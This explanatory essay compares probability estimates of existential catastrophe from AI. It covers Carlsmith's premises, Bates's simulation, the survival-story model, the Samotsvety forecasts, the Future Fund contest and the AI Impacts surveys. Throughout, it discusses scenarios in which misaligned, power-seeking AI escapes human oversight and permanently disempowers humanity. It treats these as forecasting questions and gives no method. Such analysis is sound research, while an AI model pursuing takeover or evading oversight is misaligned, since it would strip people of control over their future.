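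Soares replies that reversing the premises doesn't help, because humanity still survives if any one of the dangers fails to appear. He suggests starting instead from a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. For example, we might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who cautiously gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't Soares's own numbers. He uses them to show that the same cautious habits produce a low or high risk estimate depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

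Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do need several things to happen. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument where it naturally divides. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: the AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubts that survival requires everything on Soares's list, since people might get through with less than twenty years or with a mediocre research culture. He agrees that hidden common causes, such as a sudden leap in AI abilities or general government incompetence, could link the premises. But he sees little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives.

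Multiplying is valid if the conditional probabilities are right, and forecasters often split a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event. So the objection that using many steps makes the estimate too low holds only if Carlsmith's later probabilities are too low, and we can't tell that from the number of steps.

Soares tested on himself whether splitting the argument into more steps lowers the final estimate. He gave Carlsmith's three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and the six steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. If the six steps had biased Carlsmith to the same degree, measured in odds, correcting for it would raise his 5% to about 7%. The bias may be stronger in people who give probabilities closer to 50%, and Soares suspects that he didn't fully escape it himself. Even so, most of the gap between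 5% and 77% looks like a disagreement about AI and about how competently people would respond to it.

### What others got from the same premises

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews from people who assigned their own probabilities to the premises. Twelve of these reviewers gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to above 77% (Soares). The middle two were 2% and 3.5%. Open Philanthropy separately commissioned a review by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and recommended a $231,000 contract for it with the forecasting company Good Judgment.

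| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Eli Lifland | Soares | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% | 40% |
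| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Product if APS systems are feasible | 8% | 46% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Overall figure | 6–7%, later above 10% | 30% | above 77% | 1% |

Lifland, a forecaster, agrees with Carlsmith on the probabilities of the first step, feasibility (65%), and the last (95%). His overall estimate is 30%, six times Carlsmith's, because he assigns a higher probability to each of the four steps in between. He objects that Carlsmith's premises lead people to ask whether a particular AI will take over, when the danger lasts until nobody is in a position to deploy an AI that could. Reaching that point is much harder when there are many developers. In the same review, he gives 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it follows the six steps.

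Soares's higher chance of early arrival explains very little of his figure. If Carlsmith had used 85% for feasibility and kept everything else, he would have got 7%. Soares expects developers to have only a short time between building the first sufficiently capable system and somebody else deploying another, so he thinks they could fail even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard. He also doubts there will be trillion-dollar warnings, because he thinks few systems could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone. If a warning did come, he expects people to waste it, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith finds the pandemic a fairly compelling example, but notes that people reacted strongly to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

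Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Dividing his 77% probability of catastrophe by his 85% for feasibility gives about 90%, his probability of catastrophe if APS systems arrive by 2070. That figure doesn't apply to a forecast in which AGI arrives in 2090.

### The superforecasters' three answers

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, reviewed the report separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. The May 2023 medians use the latest forecast from everyone who took part, including those who joined later.

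The superforecasters and Carlsmith give similar chances that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The superforecasters' medians imply about 10%, and his numbers imply 14%. They disagree more about what would follow. The superforecasters give a 5% chance that the harm would grow into permanent disempowerment, against his 40%, and a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, against his 95%. Carlsmith says that this last premise is largely a question of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters.

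The six medians multiply to 0.2%, but when the superforecasters gave an overall probability, their median was 1%, five times as high. The multi-stage fallacy could explain the gap, and the survey did ask them whether multiplying had given a different answer from the one they would have reached directly. But the comparison is unreliable, because the median of a group's overall answers needn't equal the product of its medians, even if every member multiplies correctly. In the first round, in September 2022, the gap ran the other way, with medians that multiply to 0.9% and a median overall answer of 0.3%. Some individuals' direct answers were far above their own products, though. One gave 5% overall after assigning probabilities that multiply to less than 0.01%.

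Carlsmith has said that the results moved him only somewhat. The written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about events so far off, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

The superforecasters also gave a median estimate of 6% that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. This is consistent with their 1% estimate, which is not conditional on AGI and only covers the period up to 2070.

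Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 40%. If all of their 1% came from futures with AGI, their probability of catastrophe by 2070 given AGI by 2070 would be 1% ÷ 40%, or 2.5%. The other 3.5 points of the 6% would have to come between 2070 and 2200. If some of the 1% came from APS systems that fall short of AGI, even more of the 6% would come after 2070. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

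Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which covers only futures in which AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' unconditional probability for 2200 would also have to include later arrivals, and their median for AGI by 2100 was 60%. They weren't asked how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived after 2070.

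## Two models that combine the steps differently

Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a single probability. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates keeps a similar chain of steps but replaces each single probability with the full distribution of answers from a survey. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list the ways humanity might survive and ask how likely it is that all of them fail.

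### Bates's 5,000 mixed forecasters

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation that put the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI at 15% if people build it. The event is an existential catastrophe in which an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, and its probability is conditional on AGI having been invented, with no cut-off date. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the period up to 2070 and allows for the possibility that nobody can build the dangerous systems by then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

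The inputs come from 42 people Bates recruited through LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The questions don't specify a response to the danger, so the answers reflect the response each person expected.

| Step, given that AGI has been invented | All respondents | Self-described experts |
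|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems at first much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
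| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked for the overall probability directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

These averages are geometric means of odds. To get one, you turn each person's probability into odds, multiply all n odds together, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability.

Bates then replaces the averages with individual answers. For each of the six steps, a computer separately picks one person's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers. The product is what an imaginary respondent with a random mixture of other people's opinions would believe. Bates repeats this 5,000 times, using a method that Ord developed with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler to explain why we see no aliens.

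About 51% of the products were below 3%, which the Future Fund had given as an example of a figure low enough to change its priorities. About 5% were 50% or higher. The headline 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 products, and their ordinary mean is just under 10%.

The products cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and an answer of 100% on the remaining step would leave the product unchanged.

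Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, but this covers only the risk from an out-of-control AGI. The third step excludes every future in which someone orders an AGI to do something catastrophic. A respondent who thought such an order nearly certain would give that step a very low probability, and any product that included that answer would count as a low-risk world.

### Do means mislead?

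Bates says that "means are misleading" when people multiply very uncertain probabilities. A smaller example makes this easier to check. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%. Both values are equally likely, and learning one step's probability would tell us nothing about the other's. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The mean is 25%, while the median and the geometric mean are both 9%. (The geometric mean of odds, Bates's preferred average, is 12.5%.)

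If 100 civilisations were in each of the four situations, we should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of the 400 to be destroyed. A civilisation that can't tell which situation it is in should therefore put its own risk at 25%. An insurer who set premiums based on a 9% risk would collect enough for 36 payouts but have to make about 100.

Averaging each step before multiplying also gives 50% × 50% = 25%. The two methods always agree when the steps are independent, because the mean of the products then equals the product of the means. Uncertainty about the steps therefore doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe. In Bates's survey, the ordinary averages of the six sets of answers multiply to 9.7%, almost exactly the mean of the 5,000 products, so the simulation wasn't needed to find that mean. The lower figure of 1.6% comes entirely from using a different kind of average.

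In an illustration that Bates borrows from the blogger Scott Alexander, God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising. This case differs from AI risk because it averages numbers of civilisations rather than probabilities. If the coin instead set the risk from AI at 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe would be 18%.

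Still, the spread matters, because three quarters of the imaginary civilisations face a risk of 9% or less, and a civilisation that discovered its risk was 1% should behave very differently from one that discovered it was 81%. Bates gave a reader the example of a house that a bad electrician may have wired. If so, the chance of fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. You can use the mean to work out what insurance is worth before you know who did the wiring, but the spread shows why it is worth finding out. Bates therefore wants funders to spend more on learning whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to disempower them.

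Several readers objected that the Future Fund had asked for betting odds, for which the mean is the right figure. Bates replied that the preference for the geometric mean of odds was weak, that either average could be defended, and that no single number could represent the distribution. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool the opinions of different forecasters, but nobody holds the 5,000 mixed opinions. Pooling the respondents' own overall answers this way gives the 23.2% in the table.

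### When the steps move together

The mixing also assumes that a person's answer to one step is independent of their answer to the next. If the two steps in the small example had a common cause, so that both were 10% or both were 90%, the product would be either 1% or 81%. The mean would rise from 25% to 41%, but the geometric mean would still be 9%.

A reader gave Bates a more extreme example. One person assigns 10% to each of six steps and another assigns 99%, so they put the overall risk at one in a million and 94%, respectively. The mean of their views is 47%. If we instead choose each step's answer at random from one of the two people, the mean falls to about 2.6%, because most of the resulting combinations are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others.

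Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, but thought the correlations in the survey were too small to change the conclusion. Another reader suggested testing this directly by multiplying each real respondent's six answers together and comparing the results with the mixtures.

| | Mixed answers | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

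Some survey answers were missing, so the two columns would differ slightly even without correlation. Bates took the test to mean that mixing might be cutting the result by about half, which seemed tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that many of the products are small, but it doesn't support the claim that the risk is much lower than people think, since 17.3% is above the Future Fund's 15%.

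The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few of the 42 respondents. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, about four at each end, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

Bates also listed as a limitation that the model treats AGI as something people build only once. If surviving the first AGI doesn't protect us from the next, the total risk grows with each one. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

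### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues begin with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
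- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

The four stories act as layers of protection, and catastrophe happens only if every layer fails:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau, alignment fails)

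"Doom" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. A future in which AI governs humanity but leaves people a good deal of freedom would count as AI takeover but not as doom.

The formula's first two factors multiply to the probability that someone builds powerful AI, and its last two multiply to the probability of doom if someone does. Cappelen and colleagues apply the formula to five imaginary people. For each person, the last two factors give a conditional probability of doom, and all four give an unconditional one.

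| | Chance each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail (in the order above) | Powerful AI is built | Doom if it is built | Doom overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
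| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and their overall figures differ by a factor of 6,561. A sixth person thinks each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance, which gives a P(doom) between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, apparently a slip.)

None of these rows is the philosophers' own forecast. They reject the strong optimist's numbers and argue that P(doom) is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving us still gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving. To keep P(doom) below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment and oversight together would prevent doom if it did arrive.

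The long horizon makes that confidence harder to justify. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, so a ban or oversight has to last that long, and doubts about AI progress over the next few decades matter much less. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and new abilities will sometimes get ahead of safety methods designed for older systems. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year compounds to about 95% over three thousand years. Someone could reasonably give oversight a good chance of lasting until 2100 and a poor chance of lasting until 5000, so a figure from this model isn't comparable to a forecast for 2100.

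The alignment step has also drawn criticism. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper doesn't establish that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries also have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between countries relies on deterrence, which may not work against something far more powerful than we are. They also say they never claimed that alignment was very unlikely to succeed. The disagreement matters because raising the moderate optimist's estimate for alignment from 50% to 90% would lower their P(doom) from 6.25% to 1.25%.

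### What happens to the futures nobody listed

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, says that the survival-story approach reverses the usual reasoning, because one starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways humanity could survive. The arithmetic hardly changes, because Carlsmith's model also multiplies probabilities, and the failure of each of his premises is a survival story.

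The reversal changes how the models treat futures that nobody thought to list. In Carlsmith's model and Bates's, a catastrophe that skips one of the steps counts as survival, so the figure tends to be too low. In the survival-story model, humanity being saved in a fifth way counts as doom, so the figure tends to be too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised this objection to the survival-story paper, suggesting that its method gives an upper bound on the risk and that other methods may give a lower bound.

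In *Responses to Critics* (2025), the three philosophers agree in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party. You might miss a reason, but probably not an important one. They are willing to add Dung's example, in which well-behaved AIs keep the dangerous ones in check. If that story had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's P(doom) would drop from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 66% to 52%.

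Even the upper bound holds only if the four probabilities are right. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI without either ever building it. Their model would count that future as a plateau, and so as humanity surviving AI.

A number from any of these models is therefore conditional on the model's structure: which steps are on the list, whether they are independent, and what happens to everything else. Someone quoting Bates's 1.6% will probably mention that it assumes AGI is built but may forget that it also assumes the model's structure is right, which can matter more. Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments would raise the 1.6% to about 5.3% for someone who thinks the structure has a 20% chance of being wrong and that the risk is 20% if it is.

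## The Samotsvety forecasters' conditional and unconditional answers

Carlsmith, Bates and the three philosophers calculate a probability from smaller ones, whereas the members of Samotsvety, a group that began as a team on a public forecasting platform, estimated theirs directly. On 9 September 2022 Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the group whose own estimate using Carlsmith's six steps was 30%, published eleven members' pooled answers to five questions about advanced AI. Two of the answers, 25% and 38%, are easy to mistake for estimates of the same danger. Within four days a newsletter had divided one by the other and drawn the wrong conclusion.

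### Five questions from two sources

Two of the questions came from Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. He wrote there that he had expected a lot of scepticism when he and his fellow forecasters discussed Carlsmith's report, but nearly all of them seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. A reader asked for the group's forecasts on AI takeover and on when advanced AI would arrive.

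The other three questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The foundation used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace any human worker would.

| Question | All eleven | Five less involved in effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
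| Transformative AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest answer, then took the geometric mean of odds of the rest, which is the average Bates prefers. Nine answers went into each figure for the whole group. Dropping the extremes matters with this average because one answer of 98%, which has odds of 49 to 1, can raise the pooled figure a lot.

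Lifland calculated the middle column because he worried about in-group bias. It covers the five forecasters who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. These five forecasters thought advanced AI slightly more likely to arrive by 2100 than the whole group did, but gave much lower figures for takeover and catastrophe. After the trimming, each of their figures is based on only three answers.

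Lifland published the numbers without reasons because the forecasters didn't have time to write them. Most of the forecasters had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and about five had some expertise in AI. Lifland would give the pooled figures less weight than forecasts by people with good judgement who have spent a lot of time on the subject, such as Carlsmith. He would give them more weight than pooled forecasts from superforecasters, though he admits to being biased on that comparison.

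### How the 25% differs from the 38%

The 38% is conditional on somebody developing AGI by 2070, while the 25% is unconditional and so also covers futures in which nobody builds AI capable of taking over. The group gave a 19% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100 even if no earlier catastrophe prevented it.

The takeover question sets a deadline of 2100 for the takeover, while the catastrophe question sets a deadline of 2070 for AGI and none for the catastrophe. If AGI came in 2065 and destroyed humanity's prospects in 2110, that would count only towards the 38%. If it came in 2080 and took over in 2085, that would count only towards the 25%.

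The two estimates also cover different events. The 38% is for any existential catastrophe that AI causes, such as a dictator using AI to seize permanent power, while the 25% is only for takeover by misaligned AI. Lifland says the wider event made a noticeable difference to his own answer and guesses that it did for several others, although most of his concern is about takeover.

The clause "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" excludes futures in which, say, a nuclear war wrecks civilisation before anyone can build an APS system. So even the 25% is conditional on no such catastrophe happening first. The FTX Foundation's questions have no such clause, but the 38% hardly needs one, because if AGI arrives by 2070, no earlier disaster prevented it.

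The clause matters more for the two arrival figures for 2100. If the forecasters took "transformative AI" and "AGI" to mean the same thing, the drop from 81% to 73% would come entirely from earlier catastrophes, which the group would be giving about a 10% chance. Removing the clause from the takeover question would then lower 25% to between 22% and 23%. One member gave transformative AI 99.5%, but nobody gave AGI more than 80%, so that member either put the chance of an earlier catastrophe near 20% or thought the two terms meant different things.

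### Two thirds or four fifths

The fifth issue of *Future Matters*, a newsletter about longtermism (the view that safeguarding the long-run future is a moral priority), summarised the forecasts on 13 September 2022. Van der Merwe and Stafforini reported the 38% and the 25% side by side and added that takeover seemed to be roughly two thirds of the overall risk from AI (25 ÷ 38 ≈ 66%).

Lifland replied beneath the issue that this wasn't correct, because the 38% was conditional on AGI and the 25% was not. He first turned the 25% into a conditional figure and then compared it with the 38%:

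25% ÷ 81% ≈ 31%

31% ÷ 38% ≈ 82%

The group's answers imply that, out of 100 possible futures, 81 have transformative AI by 2100 and 25 end in takeover. The newsletter in effect counted 25 takeovers out of 100, although the 38% excluded futures without advanced AI. Lifland counted 25 out of 81, or about 31%.

He apologised for any lack of clarity in his post. One of the newsletter's editors took responsibility for the mistake and promised to correct it, and Future Matters now gives the share as roughly four fifths. The corrected sentence still describes the 25% as the chance of "existential catastrophe via misaligned AI takeover", which goes slightly beyond the original question. A footnote discloses that one of the two editors belongs to Samotsvety, and Lifland's post thanks Stafforini for contributing forecasts.

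### Testing the correction

Lifland claimed only that his 82% was more accurate than the newsletter's two thirds, and it is. But none of the forecasters gave the 82% figure, and it depends on assumptions that could change it by ten points or more.

He divided by the 81% for transformative AI, but the 38% assumes AGI. Dividing by the group's 73% for AGI by 2100 would have given 34%, and takeover would have made up 90% of the risk. That would also be flawed, because the 73% lacks the clause about earlier catastrophes. If the clause explains the whole difference between 81% and 73%, then reducing the 25% by the same proportion brings the answer back to 31%.

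The division also assumes that takeover happens only in futures with transformative AI, but an APS system might take over without first transforming the economy. If 3 of the 25 percentage points came from such takeovers, the takeover risk given transformative AI would be 27% and the share 71%.

The mismatch in dates could push takeover's share of the 38% the other way. Lifland's 31% averages over AI that arrives at any time before 2100, while the 38% concerns AGI that arrives by 2070. If McAleese is right that later arrival leaves more time to prepare, early arrivals are probably more dangerous. The group never published how the 81 points divide between arrivals before and after 2070. If 60 of them fall before 2070 and AI arriving later has a 20% chance of taking over, the early arrivals would need a 35% chance to bring the total to 25, and takeover would be 91% of the 38%. If the later risk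 were only 10%, takeover would account for all of it. Takeovers after 2100 by AI built before 2070 would add still more, because the 38% includes them and the 25% does not.

Calling takeover a share of existential risk also assumes that a takeover is always an existential catastrophe. In his review of Carlsmith, Lifland put the probability that it would be one at 95%. Applying that figure here would cut the share to 77%.

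One forecaster's probability of takeover, divided by their probability of transformative AI, gives their probability of takeover if the AI arrives, but this may not hold for pooled answers. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI 90% and takeover 9%, and another gives them 50% and 45%. The first thinks takeover 10% likely if the AI arrives, and the second thinks it 90% likely. Pooling those two conditional answers by the geometric mean of odds gives 50%. Pooling the original answers first gives 75% for the AI and 22% for takeover, and dividing the second by the first gives 30%. The example is extreme, but the group's ranges were too. Lifland's trimming may also have removed different people's answers from different questions.

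The same calculation for the five less involved forecasters gives 14 ÷ 86, or 16%, which is 71% of their 23%. The forecasts therefore support the claim that takeover makes up most of the risk the forecasters see, but they aren't precise enough to give its share to two digits. Asking one more question, about the probability of takeover given AGI by 2070, would have made the share clear.

In January 2023 the group met again, at the request of the research organisation Epoch, and forecast AGI under a different definition. Samotsvety (2023) counted AGI as arriving once a system could pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to unmask the machine, against a top-5% human with access to experts. According to Future Matters' *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, the pooled answer was 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041. Some of the large increase from the earlier 32% within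 twenty years of September 2022 may come from the definition, since a machine could pass for human in conversation before AI had transformed the economy. Multiplying the new 50% by the old 38% would be a similar mistake, because the two figures use different definitions of AGI.

### The question with a prize attached

Two weeks after Lifland's post, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund announced a contest built around nearly the same three questions, so its earlier request to Samotsvety was probably part of the preparation. The fund said that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the contest asked about arrival and danger separately, an entrant could argue that AGI was far off without saying whether it would be safe, or argue about its safety without saying when it would arrive.

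Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, gave its current positions. He put a 15% chance on people losing control of AGI, and humanity dying out or losing much of its potential as a result, if AGI were developed by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved that figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. He put the chance of AGI at 20% by January 2043 and 60% by January 2100, and there were prizes for moving those figures too. The numbers were his own and not necessarily the team's. He described them as fair betting odds, meaning he would be about as willing to bet for each proposition as against it.

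The prize question is narrower than the one Samotsvety answered. The fund's announcement named two dangers, losing control to AI and a few people using AI to gain massive power. Beckstead's 15% covers only the first, while Samotsvety's 38% covers both. Lifland's 31% is for takeover alone, so it is the better figure to compare with the 15%, and it is about twice as high. Taken at face value, the 38% is above the upper threshold of 35%, but the 31% is below it.

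Unlike other definitions of AGI, Beckstead's automatically includes any AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential, even if it never produced an economic boom. Catastrophe from AI without AGI is therefore impossible by definition, so multiplying his two probabilities gives the unconditional risk.

To do that multiplication for 2070, we need his probability of AGI by then, which he didn't state. He did say that in his forecast, the chance of AGI arriving in any one year declines steadily until 2100 and is about twice as high at the start as at the end. With a total probability of 60%, that comes to about 41% by 2070.

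41% × 15% ≈ 6%

This is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity at some point loses control of it, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith's original figure was 5% by 2070. Beckstead called his reasoning reasonable and the figure "perhaps somewhat low". A reader who compared 15% with 5% would see a threefold difference, although Beckstead and Carlsmith mostly agreed.

The question did not specify what response forecasters should assume, even though a high forecast might prompt work that would lower the probability. The contest was never completed. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

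Open Philanthropy (2023) called its AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced it in March and kept the conditional form, asking for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system, given AGI by 2070. The $225,000 in prizes no longer depended on crossing a threshold. An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate or the spread of their uncertainty, or by clarifying a concept.

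The Samotsvety forecasters also define AGI differently from the Future Fund. They mean AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Their definition requires only that the ability exist, whereas the Future Fund's required AI that was actually bringing about a transformation.

Open Philanthropy's judges gave probabilities from about 5% to about 50% on the catastrophe question. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had a median of 6%, near the bottom of that range, on almost the same question, with a deadline of 2200 for the catastrophe. Beckstead's 15% is also within the range. All of these figures assume AGI by 2070 and concern loss of control, so most of the tenfold spread is probably real disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

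## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys machine-learning researchers, who know the technology but, as far as Grace knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. It writes to thousands of them, whereas the Samotsvety group had eleven forecasters. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026.

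AI Impacts asks researchers four different questions about catastrophe. People often sum up the results by saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but until the latest round that was true of only one or two of the questions.

### Four questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording of the 2023 survey questions. This section uses short names for the four questions.

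- HLMI question: respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
- Undated question: how likely is it that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"?
- Control question: how likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause that outcome?
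- 100-year question: the undated question with "within the next 100 years" added.

| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Undated | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Control | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| 100-year | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

Only the HLMI question asks for a conditional probability, and only the 100-year question sets a time limit. None of the questions specifies what people will do about the danger, so each answer depends on the response that researcher expects.

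The HLMI question is the oldest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, already reported a median of 5% for "extremely bad". The medians for the five kinds of impact, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They add up to only 80%, although each respondent's five answers had to add up to 100%, so a list of medians may not describe what any one researcher believes.

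The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave high probabilities. On the undated question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Comparing the median for one question with the mean for another can make two similar sets of answers look very different.

### With a date and without one

An event can't be more likely to happen within 100 years than to happen at all, so a consistent respondent's answer to the 100-year question can't be higher than her answer to the undated one.

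AI Impacts gave each respondent the HLMI question and one of the other three, chosen at random. About half got the undated question and about a quarter got each of the others. Nobody answered both the undated question and the 100-year one, so we can't check whether any individual would give the undated question at least as high a probability. But the groups are random samples of the same population, so they should hold about the same views. If every researcher is consistent, the median, the mean and every percentile should be at least as high for the undated question as for the 100-year one, apart from sampling error.

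In the 2023 results, the medians are equal and the undated mean is higher, which is consistent with the undated probability being at least as high as the probability within a hundred years. Grace argues similarly in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the method, that if the median researcher gives 5% within a hundred years, the median for all time is presumably at least 5%.

Researchers may see danger after the first century even though the medians are equal. Suppose three researchers give 1%, 5% and 10% for the next hundred years, and 2%, 5% and 30% for all time. Both medians are 5%, but two of the three expect some later risk.

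The means are more useful here because we can subtract them. The undated mean is 1.8 percentage points higher than the 100-year mean, and this difference estimates the average probability that researchers put on a catastrophe more than a hundred years away. The answers vary widely, so the margin of error is about two points either way, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about four points. Even at four points, roughly three quarters of the risk would fall within the next century. That makes sense if HLMI is the main danger, since the same researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047.

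The 100-year question is also the most comparable to Ord's estimate of one in ten, which is unconditional and covers nearly the same period. His estimate falls between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 14.4%.

### Answers in the wrong order

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability for the control question should be no higher than the probability for the undated question, which covers every way. It was higher in both years. In 2023 the median was 10% for the control question and 5% for the undated question, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and sampling alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

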